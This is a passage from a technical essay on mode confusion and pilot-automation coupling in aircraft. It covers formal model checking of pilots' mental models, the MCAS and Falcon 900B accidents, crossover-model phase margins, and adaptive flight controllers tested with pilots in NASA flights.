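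The rules are deliberately loose. For instance, they allow the aircraft to come near its target altitude several times in a row, which is physically impossible. This looseness can cause false alarms, but the program will not miss a disagreement of this kind as long as the sequences it tries include everything the real autopilot can do. Rushby says he does not know whether his rules match the real autopilot. He wrote them to explain the method.

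Leaving ALT CAP out of the mental model was not in itself a mistake. Rushby and colleagues note that a pilot may know about ALT CAP and regard it as just the way the autopilot captures an altitude. This simplification works on every climb in which the pilot leaves the pitch controls alone near the end.

Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Leveson and Palmer had found the same flaw by examining a formal description by hand, and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found a new disagreement. Pressing the altitude hold button during the climb now disarmed capture, while in the mental model it remained armed. After he corrected that, Murφ found another. If the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel the capture when the autopilot is already in ALT CAP, capture disarms but the aircraft levels off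 anyway.

His remedy was to make the button do nothing during ALT CAP, after which the program found no errors. But ignoring a command is one of the three patterns that cause mismatches. The check succeeds because the new rule blocks the button in the mental model as well as in the machine, which assumes the pilot knows that the button does not work in this mode. A pilot who didn't know could press it and believe that the capture was cancelled. A model checker's report of no errors therefore depends on what the analyst assumes the pilot knows.

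### A definition and four causes

Rushby's equation requires the machine and the mental model to agree exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that this is stricter than necessary, and require only that the machine refine the mental model, as in Bredereke's version, so that it never does anything the user has ruled out. They also divide the mental model into two parts. REQᴹ is what the user believes about the machine's behavior, and SENSEᴹ is what the user believes about his or her own senses. With both sides again limited to the events that bear on safety, the condition for mode confusion becomes

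SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) ⋢ SENSE(REQ).

One problem they found in the Rolland wheelchair shows why a user's beliefs about his own senses belong in the formula. On a curve, the back of the chair swings outward and can come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The chair then brakes, and a user who assumes he can see every relevant obstacle cannot explain why. When the analysts replaced that assumption with an accurate account of what the user cannot see, the confusion disappeared, although the chair behaved as before.

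Each part of the formula can go wrong, and from this Bredereke and Lankenau derive four causes of mode confusion:

- The user has incorrect knowledge of the machine or its surroundings.
- The user knows the machine, but leaves out a detail that matters for safety when simplifying this knowledge for the task at hand.
- The user fails to observe an event, because it is out of sight or because his or her attention is elsewhere.
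- The user has the right knowledge and observations but processes them wrongly, for example by forgetting which mode was active.

Their main advice on hidden transitions is to minimize the choices software makes that the user cannot observe. Where the software has to make such a choice, designers should add a signal that reveals it. They see little use in teaching people that some transitions are invisible, because users must then follow several possibilities at once and can easily lose track.

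This advice also exposes a weakness in the definition of mode confusion. The formula does not count users as confused if their model of the machine is vague enough, as with the driver who thought that her car might or might not hold its speed. A design can therefore pass the test even though its users cannot predict what the machine will do.

### Designs that no mental model can track

In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) argues that most reported automation surprises come from poor design rather than from operators' incorrect knowledge. The designs are so poor, he argues, that "no plausible mental model can represent" them accurately. His clearest example is the Boeing 737 autopilot with the troublesome altitude dial.

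Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute with the altitude dial set to 27,000 feet. At 25,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to a capture mode to level off gently. At 26,000 feet, the pilot turns the dial to a new altitude. If the new altitude is 27,500 or 26,500 feet, the aircraft climbs to it and levels off. If it is 25,500 feet, the aircraft descends to it. If it is 24,500 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit.

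The autopilot has stored the altitude at which it entered capture mode, 25,000 feet. It will go to any new altitude above 25,000 feet, even one the aircraft has already passed. If the new altitude is below 25,000 feet, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and keeps climbing. The cockpit displays do not show the stored altitude.

Rushby used Murφ to check two mental models and found a failure in each. A pilot might conclude from experience that the autopilot always goes to the altitude on the dial, but the aircraft may climb away unexpectedly. The training manual instead describes a return to vertical speed mode, whose usual rules imply an unlimited climb if the new altitude is below the aircraft. A pilot who learned this would be surprised when the aircraft descended and leveled off.

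No compromise between the two models can work. In a hypothetical case, two aircraft pass 26,000 feet with identical displays, but the first entered capture mode at 25,000 feet and the second at 25,800. Both pilots then select 25,500 feet. The first aircraft descends, and the second climbs without limit. A pilot whose mental model uses only the displays must predict the same behavior for both aircraft, and so must be wrong about one of them. A pilot could read the altimeter when the mode changes and remember the figure, but Rushby considers this feasible only in theory.

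In 1989, a crew had climbed past 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which by then was 28,500 feet. In their report, they blamed the design and suggested that the autopilot should never climb above the last assigned altitude after the pilot selects a lower one. Rushby agrees that the design was at fault but disagrees with their fix, because it would prevent the unwanted climb without making the autopilot any easier to understand. He would prefer a light next to the altitude window that shows whether the aircraft will level off.

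The 737 case proves that such a design has reached airline service, but not that such designs explain most surprises. Rushby does not count how many surprises they explain, and his evidence comes from three autopilots, those of the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the 737, in which pilots had already reported the surprises his analysis reproduced. The MD-88 is also a weaker example than the 737, because its display did show that capture was no longer armed, and a pilot with a more detailed mental model could in principle have used that information. Many of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested did not know things they could have learned, such as how to leave the approach mode.

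Rushby requires a mental model to be simple as well as accurate, and the MD-88 may fail that standard too. He suggests that a system is too complex if even its simplest adequate model needs many states. He does not say how many, so people can still disagree about whether a problem comes from bad design or insufficient training.

### Where the mental model comes from

All of these comparisons require a written version of the operator's mental model, which nobody can observe. Pizziol and colleagues regard this as a serious limit, since the analyst has to make assumptions about the crew's imperfect knowledge. Bredereke and Lankenau concede that people keep learning and forgetting, and that they may describe one belief in an interview and act on another. For Rolland, they interviewed a single expert user, Lankenau himself. The program searched about 100,000 states and, once they had resolved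 the problems it found, proved that no others remained. That proof covers only Lankenau's mental model and no longer applies once that model changes.

Rushby replies that an analyst looking for bad designs can use a generic mental model instead of a particular person's. The analyst can build it from the switches and displays that the operator can see, the operator's manual, and the expectation that the machine behaves in a fairly regular way. If a plausible model of this kind fails to predict what the machine does, other people may well make the same mistake. This approach works well for finding faults but can't rule them out, because the next operator may hold a different model that is just as plausible.

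Training material is another source, meant partly to give operators a correct mental model. A flaw in the manual's description of the machine affects nearly everyone who learned from it. Rushby, drawing on the psychologist Denis Javaux, argues that operators simplify this description with experience, forgetting transitions that rarely occur and merging similar rules into one. An analyst could simplify the manual's model in the same ways and check whether it still matches the machine.

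Lankenau's model of the wheelchair shows that rules can merge in this way even for an expert. He had used Rolland extensively and had seen its source code, but he believed the steering always returned to straight ahead when the chair stood still. In fact, the user can turn the steering before moving off, and may need to do so to get around an obstacle close in front.

Pizziol and colleagues assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's rules and can go wrong only by missing a transition. Their approach, which they tested on ten pilots in a simulator, needs much less information about the pilot but leaves out misunderstandings. Nine of the pilots described by Mumaw and Billman looked at the label VNAV ALT and took no action to make sure that the descent would begin. A model in which every pilot understands every label would classify those nine as fully informed.

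*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) says that extracting an accurate mental model from an operator "remains a challenge". Most of the formal models it compared could not represent uncertainty in the operator's actions or beliefs. Few came with tools that covered the whole process, from describing the operator to completing the verification.

Large systems are another difficulty. Bolton and colleagues observe that adding a mental model enlarges the search, so analysts have used this method mainly on simple or heavily simplified systems. Model checking also has difficulty with quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. For this reason, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* combines it with simulation to study the incident on Tarom flight 381, in which the speed protection logic then used on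 Airbus aircraft surprised the crew.

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) starts from hazards instead. Its method treats people, software and organizations as parts of one system, and traces how an operator's inaccurate mental model could lead to an action that causes a loss. It can cover more of the system than a model checker, but it relies on the analysts' reasoning and cannot prove that they have found every case.

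### A function the crew had never heard of

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know that their aircraft had a function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of 737s. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, examines how MCAS affected the *trim*, the angle of the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. Pilots adjust this angle so that they don't have to keep pressure on the control column.

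An electric motor moves the stabilizer on commands from thumb switches on the control columns, the autopilot, a speed trim system and MCAS. If the autopilot trims the nose down when it should not, the pilot can pull the column back, which triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the motor. This switch does not work while MCAS is active, because MCAS was designed to push the column forward while the pilot is pulling it back.

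All three patterns occur in this design. MCAS moves the stabilizer without a command from the pilots, and keeps moving it when they pull back on the column. It also arms as a side effect when the pilots raise the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings to give extra lift at low speed.

Barshi and colleagues drew the logic of the floor switch as a state machine. The switch follows a fixed rule for a designer who knows which system is driving the motor, but a pilot who doesn't know finds that pulling back sometimes stops the nose-down trim and sometimes does nothing. Even a pilot who had read about MCAS would be uncertain if the cockpit did not show which system was active. They did this analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look, but they argue that designers could use the same method before an aircraft enters service.

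On flight 610, a faulty sensor on the left side of the aircraft gave a false angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The captain's stick shaker activated during takeoff and continued, although the aircraft was not about to stall. The crew raised the flaps, as is normal after takeoff. MCAS, which relied on the same sensor, then began to trim the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps partly extended again, which stopped the trimming. The flaps later came up again, and the cockpit transcript does not show why.

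From then on, the captain restored the trim with his thumb switch after each activation, and he kept the aircraft flying through 21 of them. He never mentioned what he was doing. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of it, with the stick shaker rattling his hands throughout. The captain then asked the first officer to take the controls. The first officer did not trim back far enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

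The crew's ignorance of MCAS is only part of the explanation. Barshi and colleagues emphasize that the confusion began earlier, with the false stall warning and a series of alerts that the left and right instruments disagreed. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about MCAS and had been reminded how to disable it. A pilot who knows about MCAS still has to work out, amid several other alarms, whether it is moving the stabilizer.

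## How delay makes an operator's corrections arrive at the wrong time

The driver's only mistake was that she kept working the accelerator too late; she had no false belief about her car. The harm from such a delay depends on how quickly the car's speed swings up and down.

Engineers express the delay as *phase lag*, an angle of the oscillation cycle in which one full swing up and down counts as 360 degrees:

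phase lag = 360° × delay / period.

Suppose the driver's speed rises and falls once every 12 seconds. If her corrections come 1 second late, they lag by 30 degrees and do little harm. If they come 6 seconds late, they lag by 180 degrees, so the acceleration she meant for the slowest point arrives at the fastest point and speeds the car up further. If her speed took two minutes to rise and fall, the same 6-second delay would be a lag of only 18 degrees.

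### The crossover model

The standard mathematical account of such a loop is the *crossover model*, which Duane McRuer and colleagues developed. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe its main idea, which is to model the human and the machine as a team. MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, gives the formula for a pilot and an aircraft:

Yp · Yc = ωc · e^(−τs) / s.

Yp is the pilot's response to an error, and Yc is the aircraft's response to the pilot. On the right-hand side, the gain ωc sets how strong the corrections are, and e^(−τs) is a delay of τ seconds. Dividing by s represents an *integrator*, which adds up its input over time. The aircraft therefore moves toward its target at a rate of ωc times the error the pilot saw τ seconds earlier. If ωc is 3 radians per second and the nose is 2 degrees too low, it will be rising at 6 degrees per second once the delay has passed.

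At the frequency ωc, the *crossover frequency*, the correction is exactly as large as the error. If it also lagged by 180 degrees, it would come back at full size in the wrong direction, and the oscillation would sustain itself. The *phase margin* is the number of degrees left before this happens. The integrator always uses up 90 of the 180 degrees, because a quantity keeps rising for as long as its rate of change is positive and so peaks a quarter of a cycle late. The delay uses up ωcτ radians, and one radian is 57.3 degrees:

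phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ωcτ.

The table uses illustrative values, with ωc fixed at 3 radians per second.

| Delay τ | Lag from the delay | Phase margin | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 52° | 38° | The oscillation dies away |
| 0.5 s | 86° | 4° | The oscillation dies away very slowly |
| 0.6 s | 103° | −13° | The oscillation grows |

The margin reaches zero when the delay is about 0.52 seconds. The loop then oscillates once every 2.1 seconds, so the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The integrator adds another quarter-cycle of lag, for a total of half a cycle.

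An operator who corrects more gently can tolerate a longer delay. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, halving ωc to 1.5 raises the margin from 4 degrees to 47, although errors then take about twice as long to correct. People under stress tend to correct harder, which reduces the margin when they most need it.

MathWorks warns that the model holds only near the crossover frequency and does not apply to sudden step inputs. A fixed τ is also a simplification, since *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* describes a human operator's delay as substantial and varying. The model also assumes that the operator has adapted to the machine. If the aircraft's response changes, the pilot's response must change to match, and a pilot who has not noticed the change keeps making corrections suited to the aircraft's old response.

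### What adds delay or changes the loop

Some delay is built into the machine. In *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers and wiring replace the mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. These systems have improved aircraft in many ways, but they also add time delays and filters to the control loop (Bachelder and Aponso, 2022, *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*).

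*Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Research Council, 1997) describes a case of this problem during flight testing of the Boeing 777 in 1994. After touchdown, the speedbrakes deployed and the nose dropped. The pilot pulled back, the nose rose too far, and he pushed forward. Each cycle took 2.5 seconds, and the aircraft's pitch lagged the elevator by about 1.4 seconds, or 200 degrees of the cycle. Engineers later changed the control software to remove a delay that occurred when the pilot reversed a large column movement.

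Delay can also appear suddenly. An *actuator*, the device that moves a control surface, has a top speed called its *rate limit*. The surface follows the pilot's small movements closely, but if the movements become slightly too large and fast, it falls behind and is still moving one way after the pilot has reversed. For example, a surface limited to 10 degrees per second can follow an oscillation at 4 radians per second only up to 2.5 degrees either way. A pilot who responds to the sluggishness by moving the stick further makes the lag worse.

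In some older aircraft, the pilot could feel this limit because the control stiffened when a hydraulic valve reached its stop. Many newer designs have no such cue, so the pilot can detect the limit only from the change in how the aircraft responds. The loop has changed much as it does in a hidden transition.

Test pilots flew an F-14 fighter on a backup control system that could move the stabilizer at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35. They approached a tanker aircraft in stages, and the F-14 handled well to within about 5 feet of the refueling basket. When the probe made contact, the aircraft pitched violently and ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Recordings from a later flight with a similar outcome showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled just before contact. He had been holding position on the tanker to within feet, but now he was aiming at the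 basket to within inches. Approaching in stages did not reveal the problem earlier because the rate limit did not matter until the last step.

During a public display in Stockholm, the pilot of a Swedish JAS 39 fighter rolled sharply to level the wings, and the aircraft reached its limits. The effective delay between the pilot's stick input and the aircraft's pitch response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. At a frequency of 3 radians per second, the extra 0.7 seconds would add 120 degrees of phase lag. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, and nobody was hurt.

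A change in the strength of the machine's response can have the same effect as a delay. According to the National Research Council, a pilot in a demanding tracking task typically has a *gain margin* of about 1.5, so a response 50 percent stronger would be enough to sustain an oscillation. In the crossover model, that gain margin corresponds to a phase margin of 30 degrees.

In April 1992, a pilot flying the YF-22, a prototype fighter, raised the landing gear at about 40 feet with the system that swivels the engine nozzles switched on, contrary to the test procedures for low altitude. Raising the gear in this state made the nose respond to the stick much more strongly than the designers intended for low, slow flight. The nose swung up and down four or five times, with the tail surfaces moving at their rate limit, and the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot, who escaped safely, first thought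 something had failed, but investigators found no malfunction. An adaptive flight controller, which retunes itself in flight, could also change how the aircraft responds without the pilot knowing.

### Aircraft-pilot coupling

The National Research Council's *Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Problems* (1997) uses the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" instead of the older "pilot-induced oscillation" to include motions that do not oscillate and to avoid presuming that the pilot is to blame, because the study found that most severe events result from deficiencies in the aircraft's design. It keeps the abbreviation PIO but redefines it as "pilot-involved oscillation".

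Instability is a property of the whole loop of pilot and aircraft. Investigators often blame the pilot because the aircraft would ordinarily have remained stable if left alone, but the same pilot's corrections would also have been harmless with less delay. Even if removing the pilot would have stopped the oscillation, the pilot did not necessarily fly badly. The committee accepts that analysts can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but believes that pilots typically cannot work this out and do it in the time available.

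The committee sorted the events by what happens in the loop.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Category I | The pilot and aircraft behave in an essentially linear way throughout. The aircraft has too much delay, or responds too strongly or too weakly. |
| Category II | The movements are large enough for rate or position limits to dominate, which adds lag. |
| Category III | The behavior of the aircraft or pilot switches to a different pattern, for example after a mode change. |
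| Non-oscillatory | The aircraft departs from the intended motion without a sustained swing, for example when automatic functions and the pilot compete for the same control surfaces. The committee counts these events within Category III. |

Category I oscillations can be mild and are common while a pilot gets used to an aircraft. Of 15 oscillations during tests of the Saab J-35 in 1960, seven occurred when a pilot was flying the type for the first time. Practice stops these oscillations, but not those caused by too much delay in the aircraft.

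The older name still appears in the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 15 Pilot-Induced Oscillations Recommendation Report* (2020), which describes a pilot who gets "out-of-phase with the airplane" while trying to control it. The report distinguishes this from *bio-dynamic coupling*, in which vibrations of a large aircraft's structure shake the hand of a pilot who is holding the control but may not be trying to correct anything.

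Engineers still find these events hard to predict. The National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* (1997) concluded that existing criteria worked best for Category I and that there were no reliable criteria for Categories II and III. It recommended extensive simulation and, where necessary, flight tests. Such testing can also miss problems, as it did with the F-14, and investigators could not recreate the YF-22 accident in piloted simulators. The US guidance reproduced in the 2020 report relied on the judgment of at least three test pilots performing demanding tasks.

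Bachelder and Aponso write that there is still no reliable quantitative method. They propose a new measure, Relative Margin Proximity, based on an experiment in which a pilot kept a symbol aligned with a target through 108 simulator runs. They varied the stick's stiffness and sensitivity, and the speed of the simulated aircraft's roll response. When they applied a computer model of the pilot to aircraft configurations from an existing database, the measure agreed with the severity ratings recorded there. But only one person flew the experiment, and people differ in how hard and how promptly they correct. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* instead tracks a pilot's gain and delay continuously to reveal problems between pilot and machine.

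### Taking over after a long time watching

An operator's timing suffers when they are out of the loop. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) cites studies of industrial plants in which experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, she writes, "particularly the refinements of gain and timing". An expert who has been monitoring an automated process may therefore make it oscillate after taking over, as a novice would.

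A practiced operator knows what an action will do and can take it without waiting to see the result. Someone out of practice has to wait for feedback, which adds delay. If the process then behaves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the machine is faulty or the correction was misjudged, and may settle on the wrong explanation. The YF-22 pilot faced the same ambiguity when he mistook the oscillation for a failure.

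Bainbridge reasons from studies of skill in manual control and did not test takeovers herself. Aviation incidents support part of her argument. The National Research Council found that oscillations are more likely when a pilot suddenly takes over from automation. In 1960, the system that damped the pitching of a T-38 trainer began to oscillate on its own. The pilot switched it off and tried to steady the aircraft. Within about a cycle, the loads reached 5 g in each direction, where 1 g is normal gravity, and they later grew to 8 g. The aircraft was oscillating 1.2 times per second, so a lag of 0.4 seconds was about half a cycle. The oscillation stopped when the pilot let go of the controls. As far as the account shows, he had not been idle for long, so his case is evidence that sudden takeovers are dangerous, but not that lost skill is.

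### Olympic Airways flight 3838

A takeover had fatal results on 14 September 1999 aboard a Falcon 900B business jet carrying a Greek government party to Bucharest. The Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000) traces the trouble to the climb out of Athens, when a warning light marked "PITCH FEEL" came on. The warning concerned the Arthur unit, which makes the control column harder to move at high speed. The unit had failed in its low-speed position, leaving the column easy to move. The captain disconnected the autopilot, tried the column and judged the forces normal. The light had come on during earlier flights, and engineers had told the crew that it should not be a problem.

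As the aircraft descended toward 15,000 feet at 332 knots, a controller cleared it to 5,000. The investigators think the crew selected the new altitude just after the autopilot had begun to capture the old one. This would have switched the autopilot to a mode that held the nose at its current angle. The captain, seeing no sign that the aircraft was leveling off, probably pulled gently on the column to help. The autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-down against his pull, so he pulled harder.

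The first of two autopilot channels then disconnected, and the resistance on the column fell abruptly by about 10 decanewtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, while the captain was still pulling. The second channel took over for about half a second and disconnected too. Over the next 24 seconds the aircraft pitched up and down ten times, with loads between +4.7 g and −3.26 g. Seven passengers died, none of whom had fastened a seat belt.

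The oscillations had an average period of 2.4 seconds, so a lag of 1.2 seconds would have been half a cycle. The flight recorder data show that during several oscillations the column moved forward as the upward load was falling and back as it was rising, so the pilot's inputs were driving the motion he was trying to stop. The recorder sampled the column position only once a second, which is not often enough to measure the exact lag.

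Delay was only part of the problem, because the failed Arthur unit also raised the gain. The investigators calculated that the force that moved the controls to 14 degrees nose-up would have moved them to only 4 degrees if the unit had worked. They assumed that the captain would have used the same force in either case, but a pilot in a loop responds to what the aircraft does. Still, the crossover model shows how a higher gain can make the loop unstable. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a fourfold increase in the crossover frequency ωc, from 1.5 to 6 rad/s, reduces the phase margin from 64 degrees to −13.

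Evidence from other flights also suggests that the loop as a whole produced the oscillations. In certification tests with the same fault at a higher speed, the oscillations died away as soon as the pilots let go of the controls. Less than a month after the accident, the copilot of another Falcon 900B pulled the column to level off without disconnecting the autopilot, and the aircraft went through four violent oscillations. The Olympic captain had far more experience on the Boeing 737-400, where pressure on the column changes the autopilot's mode and the autopilot then follows the pilot. The investigators suggest that habit from the 737, or a brief distraction, may explain why he pulled against the Falcon's autopilot. The cockpit voice recorder was not working, so what he expected can only be inferred.

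He regained control after the crew reduced thrust and the speed fell below about 240 knots. By then he was holding the column back steadily instead of reversing it with each swing. The investigators recommended changing the procedure for a failed Arthur unit, but misleading control forces remained a problem after the accident. EASA's *Pilot Training* (2013), a European safety bulletin on artificial pitch feel, refers to this flight and to a business jet upset near Moscow in 2010.

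### When pilot and autopilot have different targets

In the seconds before the Falcon's autopilot disconnected, the captain was pulling the nose up while the autopilot trimmed it down. The oscillation came after this conflict. On an Interflug Airbus A310 approaching Moscow on 11 February 1991, a similar conflict directly caused the loss of control.

A controller had told the crew to *go around*, which means to break off the landing and climb away. The captain thought the climb too steep and pushed the column forward, believing he had disconnected the autopilot. It was still engaged and, according to the Aviation Safety Network, moved the horizontal stabilizer opposite to his elevator commands, trimming the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply and stalled four times before the crew regained control. Nobody was injured, and German investigators found no technical malfunction.

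The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004), on an incident involving the related A300-600, describes the normal sequence, in which the autopilot moves the elevator to correct the flight path and the trim system then adjusts the stabilizer after a short delay. That delay did not cause the Interflug conflict, because without it the stabilizer would only have opposed the captain sooner. Gentler corrections would not have resolved the conflict either, because the captain and the autopilot were steering toward different flight paths. The captain was mistaken about the autopilot's state, as he did not know that it was still flying the aircraft.

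The same kind of conflict led to the crash of a China Airlines A300-600 at Nagoya in 1994. The FAA's account, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, describes how the copilot accidentally triggered the go-around mode and then pushed the column forward to return to the approach path. The crew engaged the autopilot while that mode was still active, and the autopilot drove the stabilizer toward its nose-up limit as the copilot pushed. The National Research Council suggests that the pilots may have expected the autopilot to bring them back to the approach path. When they finally disconnected it and tried to climb away, the nose rose to 52.6 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots and the aircraft stalled.

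## What happens when the machine adapts as well

The autopilots at Moscow and Nagoya followed fixed rules, so a pilot who studied those rules would have found them unchanged on the next flight. An *adaptive system* changes its behavior during operation in response to the operator, the task or its own performance, so what an operator learned about it last month, or ten seconds ago, may no longer be true.

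The machine's information about the operator can also be out of date. Many adaptive systems rely on an estimate of the operator's state, such as how busy or tired a controller is, or on an assumption about how a pilot moves the stick. If the estimate is old or the assumption is wrong, the machine adapts in the wrong direction.

### Two sides correcting the same error

In a hypothetical example, damage halves an aircraft's response to the stick. The pilot notices and doubles the size of her stick movements. At the same time, an adaptive controller detects the weak response and doubles the gain it applies to her commands. Either correction alone would have restored the normal response, but together they produce twice the normal response.

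| Moment | Pilot's input | Controller's gain | Damaged aircraft | Response (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the damage | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both sides double | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both sides halve | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The response is again half of what it should be, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. It would stop if the controller finished adapting before the pilot reacted, or if each side made only part of the correction. Real pilots and controllers adjust continuously instead of in steps, but the risk is the same. Hanson, Miller and colleagues warn in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* that pilot and controller can work against each other when both adjust their gain in response to the same error.

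### Model reference adaptive control

Flight control is the best-studied case because engineers can write down exactly how the controller adapts. In *model reference adaptive control*, the designer specifies a *reference model*, a calculation of how an ideal aircraft would respond to each command. The controller compares the real aircraft's response with the ideal one and retunes itself until the two match.

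Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, in *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions*, use a standard version. If x is the state of the aircraft (its speed, pitch angle and so on) and xr is the state of the reference model, the error is e = x − xr. The controller's output has a fixed part and an adaptive part:

u = −Kx − Ŵᵀσ(x).

K is a set of fixed gains, σ(x) is a list of signals calculated from the aircraft's state, and Ŵ contains the adjustable weights on those signals. The weights change at the rate

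dŴ/dt = γ σ(x) eᵀPB,

where P and B are fixed matrices and γ is the learning rate. A weight therefore changes quickly when the error is large and its signal is strong, and stops changing when the error reaches zero. If the aircraft responds too strongly, the weights shift to reduce the response.

Pilots don't see the weights Ŵ. They can notice only that the aircraft responds differently from before, and while the weights are still changing, its last response is a poor guide to the next one.

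### The limit with a delayed human

A controller of this kind can make the aircraft follow the reference model perfectly and still be part of a growing oscillation. The pilot watches the real aircraft and issues commands, which also drive the reference model. If the pilot's late corrections make the reference model swing more and more widely, the controller makes the aircraft swing with it.

Yucelen and colleagues turn this into a stability condition. They represent the human by a fixed linear rule with a reaction delay of τ seconds, and prove that the system is stable if every solution s of

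det(sI − A₀ − A_τ e^(−τs)) = 0

has a negative real part. A solution with a positive real part would be a motion that grows. The matrices A₀ and A_τ contain only the properties of the human and of the reference model. The damage to the aircraft and the learning rate do not appear, so faster learning cannot rescue a design that fails the condition.

A one-variable version is easier to follow. Suppose the reference model moves toward the pilot's command at a rate of a times the remaining distance, and the pilot commands k times the error seen τ seconds earlier. If k is greater than 1, the loop is stable only for delays shorter than

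τ* = arccos(−1/k) / (a√(k² − 1)),

with the angle in radians. For k = 3 and a = 2 per second, the limit is 0.34 seconds. Halving a, which makes the ideal aircraft more sluggish, doubles the limit to 0.68 seconds. The designer's choice of an ideal response thus decides how slow a pilot the system can tolerate.

The paper's full example, in which a pilot holds a pitch angle, is more complicated. The designs differed in μ, a setting that penalizes large control movements when the designer calculates K. With a delay below 0.386 seconds, every design examined was stable. Between 0.386 and 0.551 seconds, designs with a small or a large μ were stable, but some in between were not. Above 0.551 seconds, only designs with a larger μ were stable. With the delay held at 0.5 seconds, putting more weight on errors in pitch angle made the whole range of designs stable. These figures are for one simulated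 aircraft and one assumed pilot, and no real pilot flew the system.

The assumed pilot also never changes strategy, though a real one would. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), Tohidi and Yildiz model a pilot who adjusts his or her own control to keep the whole loop close to the crossover model, but the machine in their analysis stays fixed. *An adaptive human pilot model for adaptively controlled systems* (2021) notes the lack of models suited to an adapting human working with an adapting controller, and proposes one.

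Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, add the reaction delay, which makes the pilot's task much harder. A command given now takes effect τ seconds later, so the pilot must anticipate both where the aircraft will be by then and how the controller will have retuned itself. They prove that the errors stay bounded if the delay is below some limit, though bounded errors can still be large. The proof assumes that pilots know their own reaction delay and have trained thoroughly on the undamaged aircraft.

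### NASA's flight tests

Hanson and colleagues had pilots test adaptive control software that NASA had developed for its Space Launch System rocket. NASA was considering a mode in which the crew could steer the rocket by hand. In late 2013, engineers installed a prototype of the software in a modified F/A-18 fighter, along with a program that made the aircraft's pitch respond like the rocket's.

The controller adapts a single number, a gain that multiplies the output of the ordinary autopilot. It starts at 1 and can vary between 0.5 and 2. The gain rises when the vehicle fails to follow its commands closely. It falls when a filter called the *spectral damper* detects rapid oscillation in the control signal. The designers took this oscillation as a sign that the gain was too high and was shaking the rocket's structure or the fuel in its tanks. A third term slowly pulls the gain back toward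 1.

Two test pilots flew 25 runs of about 70 seconds each. They tried to keep the nose coming down at 0.75 degrees per second, using a needle that showed their error. They rated each run for its tendency to oscillate. The table summarizes the results under manual steering.

| Simulated condition | Effect of switching adaptation on |
|---|---|
| Normal rocket | Larger tracking error in three of four comparisons |
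| Two separate failures in the steering of the engines | Larger tracking error, although the autopilot tracked better with adaptation |
| Wind shear and two simultaneous failures | One run with growing oscillations; on a second run, error similar to that without adaptation |
| Gain too high, fuel sloshing | The pilot completed the run; without adaptation, the loads exceeded the limit after about 48 seconds |
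| Gain too high, unstable bending | The rocket still exceeded its bending limit, but much later |
| Gain too high, whole vehicle unstable | Both pilots made less aggressive inputs |

A loop between pilot and controller caused the trouble. A moderately aggressive pilot moved the stick quickly enough for the spectral damper to register the movements as unwanted vibration. The controller could not distinguish the two, so it lowered the gain. The vehicle then responded less, the pilot moved the stick more, and the gain fell further. Results were better in the conditions at the bottom of the table because the gain there was too high. Lowering it was right, even though the controller did so partly because of the pilot's inputs.

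With wind shear and failures, the gain should have stayed near 1 for about 45 seconds and then risen toward 2. On Pilot A's first run, it swung between 0.5 and 2, and he reported, "Getting into an oscillation. Seems divergent." He immediately flew the same case again and, by avoiding tight control, kept the gain close to what it had been with the autopilot flying.

That workaround may not be available when a crew needs it. Hanson and colleagues expect that a crew would steer by hand only after a failure, when people naturally correct harder. They advised against combining manual steering with the adaptive controller unless engineers changed the design. They suggested filtering rapid movements out of the pilot's commands, or using a stick that stiffens when the pilot moves it quickly.

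Two pilots are too few to show how common the problem would be, and both changed their technique during the flights. Pilot A's rating of the normal rocket without adaptation improved from 5, for growing oscillations, to 3 by the end of his flight, so some differences between runs reflect practice. The evidence for the loop is stronger, because the recordings show the stick movements, the output of the spectral damper and the falling gain together.

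### Can the controller adapt before the pilot does?

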